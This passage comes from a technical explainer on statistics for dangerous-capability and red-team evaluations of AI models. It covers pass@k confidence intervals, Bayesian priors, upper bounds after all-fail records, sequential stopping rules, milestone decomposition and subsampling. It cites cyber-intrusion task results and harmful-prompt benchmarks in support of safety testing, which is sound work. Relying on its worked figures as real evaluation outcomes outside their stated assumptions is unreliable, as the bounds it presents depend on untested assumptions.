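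Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, an approximate method that in their simulations was narrower than Clopper–Pearson and still had good coverage on average over all success rates. Its coverage is worse near zero. With 20 attempts and p = 0.008, it contains p only 85% of the time, because a single success raises its lower limit to 0.009. For the example above, it gives 9% to 93% for pass@10. The upper end barely moves, so the interval is narrower almost entirely because of a higher lower end, which the data do not fully justify. When successes are rare and someone plans to cite the lower end as proof of capability, Clopper–Pearson is the safer choice.

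### From one task to many

With T tasks, the evaluator computes the unbiased pass@k estimate for each task and averages the results. For a claim about new tasks of the same kind, the standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the T estimates divided by √T.

With few tasks, the multiplier of 1.96 is too small. *EpiBench* uses Student's t distribution over its task averages, which allows for the error in estimating their spread. The multiplier is 2.05 for 30 tasks, 2.26 for 10 and 4.30 for 3. This method still assumes that the average across tasks is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful if most tasks score zero.

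The alternative is to resample whole tasks, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* does for single-attempt success rates. The same procedure works for pass@k, but the upper end of the interval can be too low when successes are rare. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and succeeds once in all 400. Estimated pass@10 is 50% on one task and 0 on the rest, an average of 2.5%. The resampled averages depend only on how many copies of the solved task each resample includes, and the percentile interval runs from 0 to 7.5%. Yet if the model had a 1% chance of success per attempt on every task, pass@10 would be 9.6%, and the model would still succeed at most once in 400 attempts 9% of the time. The interval excludes 9.6% because resampling treats the 19 unsolved tasks as impossible.

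If the claim concerns only the tasks on the list, the standard error is the square root of the sum of the exact per-task variances, divided by the number of tasks, T. For the three tasks in the hypothetical log, with 6, 1 and 0 successes in ten attempts, the unbiased estimates of pass@5 are 1, 0.5 and 0. Their average is 0.50, with a standard error of 0.11 and a normal interval from 0.29 to 0.71.

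That interval is again computed as if task C's failures proved that p is zero. A cruder method guarantees at least 95% coverage. It divides the 5% error by the number of tasks, T, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each task at the resulting level, which is 98.3% in the example. Each interval is then converted to pass@k, and the lower ends and upper ends are averaged separately. All T intervals contain their true values simultaneously at least 95% of the time, and whenever they do, the true average lies between the two averaged ends.

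| Task | Unbiased pass@5 | Exact 98.3% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A (6 of 10) | 1.00 | 0.69 to 1.00 |
| B (1 of 10) | 0.50 | 0.00 to 0.97 |
| C (0 of 10) | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.91 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.23 to 0.96 |

The upper end rises from 0.71 to 0.96, almost entirely because of tasks B and C. With dozens of tasks, this method gives an interval much wider than necessary, since the individual intervals almost never all err in the same direction. But for a handful of tasks with few successes, a reliable interval is more useful than a narrow one that ignores the failures.

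### Bayesian intervals and the weight of the prior

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution over the values of p that the analyst considers plausible before seeing any results. Updating the prior with the results gives a posterior, and a 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. The usual prior for a success rate is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b). After c successes in n attempts, the posterior is Beta(a + c, b + n − c), so the prior in effect adds a to the number of successes and b to the number of failures. Beta(1, 1) is uniform, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely.

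Hariri and colleagues give each question its own uniform prior, treat the list of questions as fixed, and report the mean success rate instead of pass@k. Their main evidence comes from 11 models that each answered four sets of competition mathematics problems 80 times. On two of the sets, rankings by mean success rate settled after about 44 and 27 attempts per problem, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best version of pass@k. But they used the ranking by mean success rate after 80 attempts as the correct one, which favored the mean in this comparison.

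Mean success rate and pass@k are not interchangeable for misuse questions. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten tasks on any given attempt, while another always solves one task and never solves the other nine. Both have a mean success rate of 10%, but with ten attempts per task, the first has a pass@10 of 65% and the second has a pass@10 of 10%.

Bowyer and colleagues also estimate mean accuracy, but their model for grouped questions links the groups. When the model is applied to repeated attempts, each task is a group. The overall success rate θ has a uniform prior, a second parameter d controls how much tasks differ, and each task's success probability p comes from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)). To fit the model, they draw many pairs of θ and d from their priors, weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed success counts, and resample the pairs according to those weights.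 In their simulations of grouped questions, only this method had the right coverage at every sample size, though they generated the data from the same model. An evaluator can convert each resampled pair into pass@k for a new task and use the middle 95% of these values as a credible interval.

The separate-prior model is even easier to convert. The software library for *Don't Pass@k*, scorio, does this with a closed formula and uses a uniform prior by default. The table shows how the posterior mean of pass@10 after 20 attempts at one task changes with the prior. Beta(½, ½), the Jeffreys prior, is another common default, and Beta(1, 99) represents a belief that the success rate is around 1%.

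| Prior for p | No successes | 1 success | 5 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 32% | 55% | 93% |
| Beta(½, ½) | 18% | 46% | 92% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 8% | 15% | 39% |

With five successes, the two default priors give similar results, and only a prior equivalent to 100 attempts can outweigh the data. The prior largely determines the result when there is one success or none.

Separate priors are more misleading when the evaluator averages over tasks. Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at each of 100 tasks. Each task then has a posterior mean of 32%, and because scorio treats the tasks as independent, its interval for average pass@10 runs only from 28% to 37%. The interval excludes zero even though all 2,000 attempts failed, and adding more tasks with the same results would narrow it further around 32%. In the linked model of Bowyer and colleagues, the same results give a posterior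 mean of about 1% for a new task, because failures on each task count as evidence about the others.

Linking tasks can make an estimate too low. If one of those 100 tasks had a single success, the linked model would put that task's pass@10 at about a third, compared with 55% under a separate uniform prior. The lower estimate is reasonable if the tasks are closely related, but dangerous if the solved task tests a different skill from the other 99. Evaluators should therefore link only tasks that they would expect to be similar before seeing the results.

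Several recent papers use linked models of this kind. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) proposes one as an alternative to the bootstrap and illustrates it with tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions, where linking reduces the extra noise from the smallest task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which compared novices using a language model with novices using only the internet, fitted both separate and linked models to five laboratory tasks. It selected a linked model by cross-validation, which tests how well each model predicts results left out of the fit. Selecting a model this way is better than assuming the tasks are similar, although five tasks give little evidence about how tasks vary.

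A single beta distribution may also fit the spread of task difficulty poorly. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a mixture of several beta distributions, and its estimates from five attempts per task closely followed a reference based on 80. This is encouraging for evaluators who can run only a few attempts, but it does not show that the intervals have the right coverage.

A 95% credible interval with a uniform prior has exactly 95% coverage on average when true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but its coverage at a particular p can be lower. At p = 0.01, with 20 attempts, coverage is 82%. Evaluators who report a Bayesian interval for rare successes should therefore show it under at least two priors and include the exact interval for each important task.

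### Running two to four times k attempts

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that pass@k estimates are stable enough when the number of attempts per problem, n, is between 2k and 4k. *QuestA* also keeps n at 2k or more. To support their advice, Fang and colleagues calculate the margin of error in the worst case, where every problem has the success probability p at which the unbiased estimator varies most. With 32 attempts and k = 16, this worst-case 95% margin is ±2.9 points for a benchmark of 500 problems and ±5.0 points for one of 164. With 128 attempts and k = 32, it is ±3.4 points for 164 problems and ±7.9 points for 30.

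These margins are small because they are for averages over problems. The margin for a single problem is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of problems, which makes it about ±64 points at n = 2k and ±43 at n = 4k. The variance peaks near p = 1/(2k), where the standard error is roughly 0.43 × √(k/n), so the worst-case margin depends on the ratio of n to k. To reduce that margin to ±10 points on one task, an evaluator would need about 70 times k attempts. An average over 40 fixed tasks has about the same margin at n = 2k.

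Fang and colleagues expect less noise in practice, since few benchmarks have the worst p on every problem. But for k = 10 the worst p is 0.05. A model with that success rate rarely succeeds on a single attempt but could pose a real threat over several, and dangerous capability evaluations are partly meant to find such cases. The next table keeps the observed rate at 5% and varies only the number of attempts.

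| Attempts (n) | Successes | Unbiased pass@10 | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2k) | 1 | 50% | 1% to 94% |
| 40 (4k) | 2 | 44% | 6% to 84% |
| 100 (10k) | 5 | 42% | 15% to 70% |

Even these rows apply only if the successes occur. At p = 0.05, a model has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, yet it would fail every attempt in 36% of 20-attempt evaluations and 13% of 40-attempt evaluations.

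The margins also leave out uncertainty from the choice of problems. One decoding method that Fang and colleagues tested averaged a pass@k of 31% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. If most problems are either almost always or almost never solved within k attempts, the margin for new problems of the same kind is up to ±17 points, about twice the ±7.9 for these 30 problems alone.

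## What a record without successes can show

When every attempt at a task fails, the exact interval from the previous section reduces to a one-line formula. By this formula, most claims that a model lacks a capability need far more attempts than evaluators usually run. Splitting a long task into stages can greatly reduce the number needed, but only under assumptions that evaluators cannot check with the data.

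### The exact bound after n failures

The 95% upper bound is the p at which the chance of n straight failures has dropped to 5%, since any higher p would make an all-fail record rarer still. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If all n independent attempts fail, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success probability p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is 26% after ten failures and 3% after a hundred. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at 31% after ten failures.

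For a claim about k attempts, the bound on p converts to

pass@k ≤ 1 − 0.05^(k/n),

so only the ratio of n to k matters.

| Failures observed (n) | 95% upper bound on pass@k |
|---|---|
| k | 95% |
| 2k | 78% |
| 4k | 53% |
| 10k | 26% |
| 28k | 10% |
| 58k | 5% |
| 298k | 1% |

The bound in the first row is high because a model that succeeds within k attempts 95% of the time still fails all k of them 5% of the time, so k failures cannot rule it out. Fang and colleagues recommend two to four times k attempts for estimating pass@k, but if none succeeds, the bound is still above 50%. If an attacker gets 100 tries, an evaluator needs about 5,800 failures with no successes to bring the bound down to 5%.

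Short records exclude very little. ChatGPT agent's 16 failures at Simple Privilege Escalation, for example, were compatible with a pass@12 of up to 89%.

The bound also applies only to the version of the model the evaluator tested. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview that solved Cooling Tower also solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and AISI concludes that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model. With so few attempts, an apparent improvement can also be due to luck. If three successes fell at random among 20 attempts, all three would land in the last ten 11% of the time, so a change from 0 of 10 to 3 of 10 is only weak evidence of improvement.

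When every attempt at every one of T tasks fails, the evaluator can pool the failures to bound average pass@k over those tasks:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − 0.05^(k/(nT)).

This holds however much the tasks differ, because for a given average success rate, an all-fail record is most likely when all tasks are equally hard. With 20 failures at each of 100 tasks, average pass@10 is at most 1.5%, whereas a separate uniform prior for each task gives an estimate of 32%. But pooling does not lower the bound on the model's chance of solving at least one task. Given ten attempts at each, that chance could still be as high as 78%, the same as the bound for a single task, because the model might be able to solve only one of them.

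### How many attempts an absence claim needs

Under Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's one-sided test, n failures with no successes are enough to conclude that a capability is absent if (1 − p0)^n ≤ 0.05, where p0 is the safety threshold. Thresholds of 10%, 1% and 0.1% require 29, 299 and 2,995 failures, respectively.

The power of the test is the chance that its result will justify concluding that the capability is absent when p is below p0. With ten attempts and a threshold of 10%, the power is zero. A model at the threshold fails all ten attempts 35% of the time, so ten failures cannot justify that conclusion, even for a model that never succeeds. Unless an attempt succeeds, such an evaluation can only produce a negative finding, so the underpowered findings that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi identified are weak evidence of absence.

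A test with the minimum number of attempts also has low power when the model's true success rate is below p0 but above zero. Suppose p0 is 1%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% gets through 299 attempts without a success only 74% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 0.5% does so 22% of the time. The evaluator can raise the power by planning a longer test that allows a few successes. For a true rate of 0.1%, the power is 92% with 473 attempts and at most one success, and 97% with 628 attempts and at most two. The evaluator has to fix the number of attempts and the number of allowed successes before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could respond to each success by extending the test until the model passes.

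*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to public sets of harmful prompts, where a "success" is a harmful answer. AdvBench has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, which is good evidence against a rate of 1%. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% would get the same result 59% of the time. Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than bounding one model's rate. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to detect with 80% power that a new model has half the harm rate of an older model whose rate is 1%.

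Kaur also uses a likelihood ratio to measure how far a clean result should shift a reader's beliefs. The ratio divides the result's probability under an acceptable rate by its probability under an unacceptable one. For AdvBench, a clean result is 14 times more probable at 0.5% than at 1%, but only 1.3 times more probable at 0.05% than at 0.1%. A regulator who starts from even odds between the two rates and considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should require a ratio of 100. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts when the unacceptable rate is 1% and 9,204 when it is 0.1%. These numbers are about three times those from the one-sided test, mainly because the result has to distinguish the unacceptable rate from a rate half as large.

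These sample sizes count independent attempts. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the previous answer, Kaur counts this as one attempt. A second attempt begins only when someone starts again from scratch. Counting each prompt separately would overstate the sample size a hundredfold.

An all-fail record can also come from a broken test. If the agent's tools crash on every run, the upper bound is correct for that setup but useless for judging the model. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. Suppose the procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failure then shifts the odds toward "acceptable" by a factor of nine. If the procedure instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five failures shift the odds by a factor of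 less than eight. Kaur says developers often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often the test succeeds on them. A positive control can show that a setup works, but an untried setup might work better.

### Stopping early and testing several capabilities

A fixed sample size requires unnecessary attempts when the answer becomes clear early. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore propose a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The evaluator chooses an unacceptable success rate, p0, and a clearly acceptable one, p1. After each attempt, the evaluator calculates how many times more probable the whole record is under p1 than under p0. In one simple version, the evaluator stops testing and concludes that the capability is absent when this ratio reaches 20. The evaluator also stops if the ratio falls to 1/20, but without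 concluding that the capability is absent.

With p0 = 10% and p1 = 1%, each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each success divides it by 10. The ratio passes 20 after 32 straight failures, and one success undoes the effect of about 24. If the true rate is 1%, the sequential test takes about 41 attempts on average, while a fixed-size test with similar error rates needs 61 and allows two successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent. But no stopping rule can lower the minimum number of straight failures needed to conclude absence. With a 10% threshold, 28 are too few for a valid 95% test, because a model with p = 0.1 produces that record 5.2% of the time.

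Checking the ratio after every attempt is safe because, if p is 10% or more, the chance that the ratio *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The exact bound from the start of this section doesn't limit the error in this way. An evaluator who recomputes it after every attempt and stops once it drops below 10% could stop after 29 failures, 46 attempts with one success, 61 with two, or 76 with three. A model with p = 0.1 would meet one of these conditions 10% of the time, which is twice the stated error.

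The problem gets worse the more often an analyst checks the data. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating game-playing agents, simulated comparisons with no true effect. The simulated analyst monitored an ordinary confidence interval throughout, stopped at the first favorable result, and wrongly claimed an effect in 61% of the comparisons.

Evaluators can convert an existing fixed-size test into one that can stop early. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) calculate after each observation how likely the planned test is to reject the null hypothesis, assuming that hypothesis is true for the data not yet collected. Testing can stop once this probability is high enough.

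Open-ended testing needs a different bound, because testers are looking for any harmful behavior and may fix each kind they find. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next run shows a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The bound holds at every point in the test simultaneously, so a developer can keep checking it and stop when it is low enough. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it was even tighter than a standard bound that is valid only at one preset sample size. But it assumes that test inputs resemble those in deployment, or differ from them in a known way, so it gives little information about a determined attacker whose inputs the testers cannot anticipate.

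Testing several capabilities raises the chance of at least one false absence claim. If ten capabilities are all exactly at their thresholds, and each is tested independently with a 5% chance of error, that chance is 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, which raises the number of failures required for a 1% threshold from 299 to 528 per capability. The Simes correction is less strict. It ranks the tests from strongest to weakest evidence and compares their p-values with 0.5%, 1%, and so on up to 5%. On its own, the Simes test supports only the claim that at least one of the ten capabilities is absent, which is rarely what a safety report needs.

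An evaluator who tests ten capabilities and reports whichever ones pass needs to correct for multiple comparisons. No correction is necessary if the evaluator will claim only that all ten capabilities are absent, and only if all ten tests pass. That claim can be false only if at least one capability is present at its threshold and still passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

### Splitting a long task into milestones

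Hundreds of complete attempts may be unaffordable when each one takes an agent many hours. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a shortcut in 2024. They divided a task into milestones that the agent must pass in order, started the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each, and estimated the chance of passing each one separately. The probability of completing the whole task is then

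p = P(first milestone) × P(second, given the first) × … × P(last, given all the others).

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time, so p, its chance of completing the task, is 1 in 400. There is a 78% chance that a hundred complete attempts would all fail, and most would end at the first milestone, providing no data on the second. With a hundred runs at each milestone, the agent would probably pass each about five times, and the resulting estimate of p would have about a tenth of the variance of the estimate from complete attempts.

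The estimate can still be wrong if the agent has other ways to complete the task. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ten tasks chosen for their strict sequence of steps, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran 100 complete attempts at each task and 100 runs at each milestone. When they counted a complete attempt as successful only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one task. When they judged only the final answer, it fell outside on seven, and the method consistently underestimated success.

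Grading by final answer is the relevant test for dangerous capabilities, because an attack does the same harm whether or not the attacker followed the evaluator's plan. The underestimates are also likely to be larger on realistic tasks. Højmark and colleagues give the example of debugging a large codebase, where an agent could sensibly begin with any of several bugs.

If the agent never passes a milestone, Phuong and colleagues use a second method, called expert best-of-N. The model proposes several next actions, and a human expert goes through them in order of the probability the model gave each one and picks the first that is useful. Picking action number i multiplies the estimated success probability by 1/(i(i + 1)), so the estimate halves even when the model's first choice is right, and ten trivial steps would reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates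 bore little relation to true success rates and were always too low. The estimates should therefore not be used as evidence that a model lacks a capability.

### What a failed attempt erases

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what it means when an agent fails every run at every milestone. It focuses on campaigns, in which someone keeps trying until a budget of B milestone attempts runs out. A milestone attempt is a single try at one milestone rather than a complete attempt at the task.

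What a record without successes can show depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and retries the next one. Checkpoints that save progress only at certain milestones fall between the two.

With four milestones and full reset, the agent needs four successes in a row. Such a run can end at any of B − 3 points in the campaign, and each possible run has a probability of at most p1 × p2 × p3 × p4, where these are the chances of passing each milestone. Adding up the possibilities gives

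chance of completing the task ≤ (B − 3) × p1 × p2 × p3 × p4.

Under full retention, the four successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. The number of possible patterns grows roughly with the fourth power of B, so the risk rises much faster.

They apply the model to a published record in which two of Google's models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, failed all ten unaided runs at each of the four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". At 97.5% confidence, the product of the four milestone probabilities is largest when all four are equal, and solving (1 − p)^40 = 0.025 gives 8.8% for each. The chance that one complete attempt succeeds is then at most 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. Phuong and colleagues had reported a Bayesian bound of just under 1 in 2,700 from the same record. An evaluator who ran only complete attempts would need about 61,000 straight failures to reach 1 in 16,600,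 so the bound is this low almost entirely because of the assumption that the agent must pass the four milestones in order.

For a campaign, the same forty failures show that the risk of completion stays below 1% for up to 169 milestone attempts under full reset. A computer-assisted proof raises this limit to 185. Under full retention, the limit is 10. By the same counting argument, a single checkpoint halfway through the task would reduce the limit from 169 to 20.

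The next table shows how the limits change when one input changes.

| Record and claim | Full reset | Full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milestones, 10 failures each, 1% risk | 169 | 10 |
| 5 failures each | 15 | 6 |
| 20 failures each | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 failures each | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 milestones | 8 | 4 |
| 6 milestones | 222,455 | 31 |
| 0.1% risk | 19 | 6 |

Doubling the failures from 10 to 20 per milestone multiplies the full-reset limit by 14 but does not quite double the full-retention limit. To show that a larger campaign of a million milestone attempts carries a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failures under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

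Real attackers usually keep some of their progress after a failure. A stolen password still works after the next step fails, and an agent can save its code and notes. Having to start over is more plausible if a failed step alerts a defender who shuts the intruder out. Unless an evaluator can show that failures erase progress, it is safer to assume that attackers keep all of it.

The result also depends too heavily on the number of milestones. Sixty failures spread over three milestones certify 49 milestone attempts under full reset, while sixty spread over six certify 222,455. The longer chain is legitimate only if the agent has to pass all six milestones in order. An evaluator who divides a task more finely than that can make a far stronger claim from the same amount of testing without learning anything more about the model.

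Even with the right chain and the right reset rule, the bound depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. The agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment must never exceed its chance from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. The evaluation does not test this assumption, which could fail if the agent learns from its failures or reaches a milestone with useful information that the prepared state lacks.

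Using prepared states can also hide correlation between successes at different milestones. Suppose that in 8.8% of campaigns the agent finds an approach that makes every step succeed, and in the rest every step fails. Tests from fresh prepared states would show a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone. For two milestones, the model multiplies these rates to give a 0.8% chance of passing both in two tries, but the true chance is 8.8%.

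Complete attempts can expose errors in the milestone model. If the chance of success were at most 1 in 16,600, the probability of any success in a hundred complete attempts would be at most about 0.6%, so a success would be strong evidence against the model. A hundred failures would support the model much less, because by themselves they only limit the chance of success to below about 3%.

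## Subsampling and the m-out-of-n bootstrap

Binomial formulas give exact bounds for pass-or-fail results. When attempts are graded, for example by steps completed, no such formula exists for the model's ceiling unless the evaluator knows the shape of the score distribution. Resampling can still work if each resample is much smaller than the full set of scores. With 100 scores, an ordinary bootstrap resample includes the top score 63% of the time, but a resample of ten includes it only about 10% of the time. The best score in a small resample is therefore usually lower than the best observed score, and the gap indicates how far the best observed score may be below the ceiling.

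### How the two procedures work

Subsampling draws b of the n attempts without replacement, while the m-out-of-n bootstrap draws m with replacement. Both need a convergence rate, τ_n, which describes how quickly the statistic's error shrinks as n grows. The error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so τ_n = √n. The gap between the highest of n uniform scores and their upper limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so τ_n = n. Computing a 95% interval from T, the statistic for all n attempts, takes five steps.

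1. Choose a resample size, b or m, much smaller than n.
2. Draw that many attempts at random, without replacement for subsampling or with replacement for the m-out-of-n bootstrap, and recompute the statistic. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
3. Subtract T from each recomputed value and multiply the difference by the rate at the resample size, τ_b or τ_m.
4. Find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the rescaled differences, q_low and q_high.
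5. Report the interval from T − q_high/τ_n to T − q_low/τ_n.

Step 5 reverses the percentiles because a statistic that is usually too low in resamples was probably too low in the full log. The rescaling is necessary because errors are larger in a small resample than in the full log.

Horowitz explains that subsampling works where the bootstrap does not because a subsample of b attempts is a smaller random sample from the true distribution, whereas a bootstrap resample is drawn from the observed scores. Subsampling's only approximation is using T in place of the true value, and T's error is small compared with a subsample's error when b is much smaller than n. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 attempts from 100, so in practice the analyst uses a random selection of the possible subsamples.

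### The ceiling of 100 uniform scores

Suppose again that scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown ceiling θ, and let M be the best of 100. For a one-sided 95% upper bound, the analyst needs only the 5th percentile of the subsample maxima, q. With τ_n = n, the bound is

M + (b/n)(M − q).

With b = 10, q is the score 24 places below the top, which is on average 24% lower than M, so the upper bound is about 1.024 × M. The exact bound is M/0.05^(1/100), or 1.030 × M, because all 100 scores fall below 0.05^(1/100) × θ 5% of the time.

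The coverage of the subsampling bound also has an exact formula when scores are uniform. If q is r places below the top score, the bound is above θ with probability 1 − (1 + b/n)^(−r), because the gaps between neighboring scores, including the gap between M and θ, are distributed like independent exponential variables divided by their sum.

| Method | Resamples that include the top score | Average upper bound | Coverage |
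|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling, b = 5 | 5% | 1.022 × M | 88% |
| Subsampling, b = 10 | 10% | 1.024 × M | 90% |
| Subsampling, b = 20 | 20% | 1.024 × M | 89% |
| Subsampling, b = 50 | 50% | 1.020 × M | 80% |
| Ordinary bootstrap, reflected | 63% | 1.020 × M | 75% |
| Exact formula | n/a | 1.030 × M | 95% |

The bounds are similar on average but differ in reliability. With b = 50, the bound depends on the distance between the top score and the fifth-highest, which varies a lot from sample to sample. With b = 10, it depends on the distance between the top score and the 25th-highest, which is much more stable. Even the best choice in the table has coverage five percentage points below 95%. Coverage improves slowly with more data, reaching 94% for 1,000 scores and b = 30.

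Part of the shortfall comes from using M in place of θ in step 3. Romano and Shaikh (2012), in *On the Uniform Asymptotic Validity of Subsampling and the Bootstrap*, describe an alternative that avoids this substitution. The analyst tests every candidate value of θ, measuring the subsample gaps from the candidate itself, and keeps the values that the test does not reject. For a maximum, this gives the upper bound

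(τ_n M − τ_b q)/(τ_n − τ_b),

which averages 1.027 × M in the example and raises coverage from 90% to 92%.

Bickel, Götze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, simulated the same problem for a minimum instead of a maximum, using a 90% lower bound on the smallest value a variable can take. The ordinary bootstrap's coverage was 75% with 50, 100 or 400 observations. Resamples of 16 raised coverage to 82% with 50 observations and 87% with 100. Larger resamples, of 30 and 40 respectively, reached only 78% and 82%. Extrapolating from two resample sizes made coverage worse, though it can help with averages.

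### What the theory requires

The theory behind these methods applies as n grows without limit, provided the resample size also grows, but more slowly, so that b/n or m/n tends to zero. The analyst also needs to know the convergence rate or estimate it well.

In 1986, according to Horowitz, Swanepoel showed when the m-out-of-n bootstrap works for a maximum. Politis and Romano (1994), in *Large Sample Confidence Regions Based on Subsamples under Minimal Assumptions*, proved a much more general result for subsampling. Their result essentially requires only that the rescaled statistic converge to some limiting distribution, which need not be normal.

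Sampling with replacement needs a further condition, because some attempts appear more than once in a resample. Bickel and colleagues show that the m-out-of-n bootstrap still works if about √m repeats barely change the statistic. Repeats do not affect a maximum, but they would distort a count of the different exploits a model found, since the same exploit would appear several times in one resample.

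Subsampling applies more widely than the ordinary bootstrap but is usually less accurate where both work. Horowitz gives its error as proportional to n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) or better for the ordinary bootstrap in most settings where it works. Halving the error would therefore take eight times as many attempts with subsampling, but at most four times as many with the bootstrap. Dalitz and Lögler (2024) compared the two on a simple average in *moonboot*, a paper on their software package for these methods, and found subsampling competitive only with roughly 2,000 observations or more and a lucky choice of m.

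### Finding the convergence rate

For a maximum, the rate depends on how often scores come close to the ceiling. It is n if scores are uniform and √n if their density falls linearly to zero at the ceiling. The linear decline may be more realistic for a long intrusion task, where near-perfect attempts are rarer than mediocre ones.

Using the wrong rate can do more harm than using the wrong resample size. Suppose scores follow the falling density and the analyst subsamples with n = 100 and b = 10. With the correct rate, the five-step procedure's 95% upper bound covers the ceiling 76% of the time, and testing candidate values raises this to 92%. If the analyst wrongly assumes a rate of n, the five-step bound covers the ceiling only 18% of the time.

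An analyst who does not know the rate can estimate it by comparing results across resample sizes, a method that Bertail, Politis and Romano published in 1999. If the rate is n^β, the variance of the recomputed statistic is proportional to m^(−2β). The analyst computes this variance at several resample sizes, plots its logarithm against the logarithm of m, and fits a straight line, whose slope estimates −2β.

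Dalitz and Lögler found that the estimate of β depends heavily on which subsample sizes the analyst compares. For the maximum of 100 uniform scores, where β is 1, sizes from about 3 to 10 gave an average estimate of 0.68, while sizes from about 6 to 40 gave 0.96. In the uniform example, an estimate of 0.68 would put the upper bound at 1.050 × M instead of 1.024 × M. The larger sizes also worked better for a rank correlation but worse for an average, and no single range suited every statistic. Dalitz and Lögler recommend instead simulating data from a plausible model and measuring how the variance changes with n. But for a capability ceiling, that model has to assume how scores thin out near the top, which the evaluator does not know.

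### Choosing the resample size

The requirement that m grow more slowly than n allows almost any m for a particular log. For n = 100, both 5 and 50 are consistent with some rule that satisfies it. A common starting point is √n. *On the Choice of m in the m Out of n Bootstrap* (Bickel and Sakov, 2008) analyzes a rule that instead chooses m from the data, based on a range of sizes over which the distribution of rescaled differences barely changes.

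1. List candidate sizes by multiplying n repeatedly by 0.75 and rounding up. For n = 100, the list begins 100, 75, 57, 43, 32, 24, 18, 14, 11, 8.
2. Carry out steps 2 and 3 of the basic procedure at each size.
3. Measure how much the results differ between each pair of neighboring sizes, using the largest vertical distance between their cumulative distributions.
4. Choose the size at which this distance is smallest.

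Politis, Romano and Wolf (1999), in *On the Asymptotic Theory of Subsampling*, extend the proof that subsampling is valid to subsample sizes chosen from the data. In the simulations by Dalitz and Lögler, coverage under the Bickel–Sakov rule approached 95% as n grew for all four statistics they tested, including the uniform maximum. A competing rule, which picks the m at which the interval's endpoints are most stable, did much worse. Its m was always roughly proportional to n, so m/n never approached zero, and for one statistic its coverage stayed near 70% even in large samples.

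The resample size m chosen by the Bickel–Sakov rule varied considerably between simulated samples. The rule compares rescaled differences, so an error in the convergence rate also distorts the choice of m.

The difficulty remains even with a large sample. *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) tests the m-out-of-n bootstrap on a regression method for yes-or-no outcomes. With 2,000 observations, resamples of 45 and of 438 both produced lopsided distributions and intervals that were too wide. Evaluators should therefore report the interval at several resample sizes. If the interval changes substantially from one size to another, this method cannot produce a precise interval from the data.

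### Subsampling for pass@k

On a pass-or-fail task, the useful target is pass@k, since the highest possible score is trivially 1 and there is no point in estimating it. The evaluator estimates pass@k by averaging over all groups of k attempts, then measures the estimate's error by repeatedly subsampling b of the n attempts, with k well below b and b well below n. For a fixed k, the estimate converges at rate √n.

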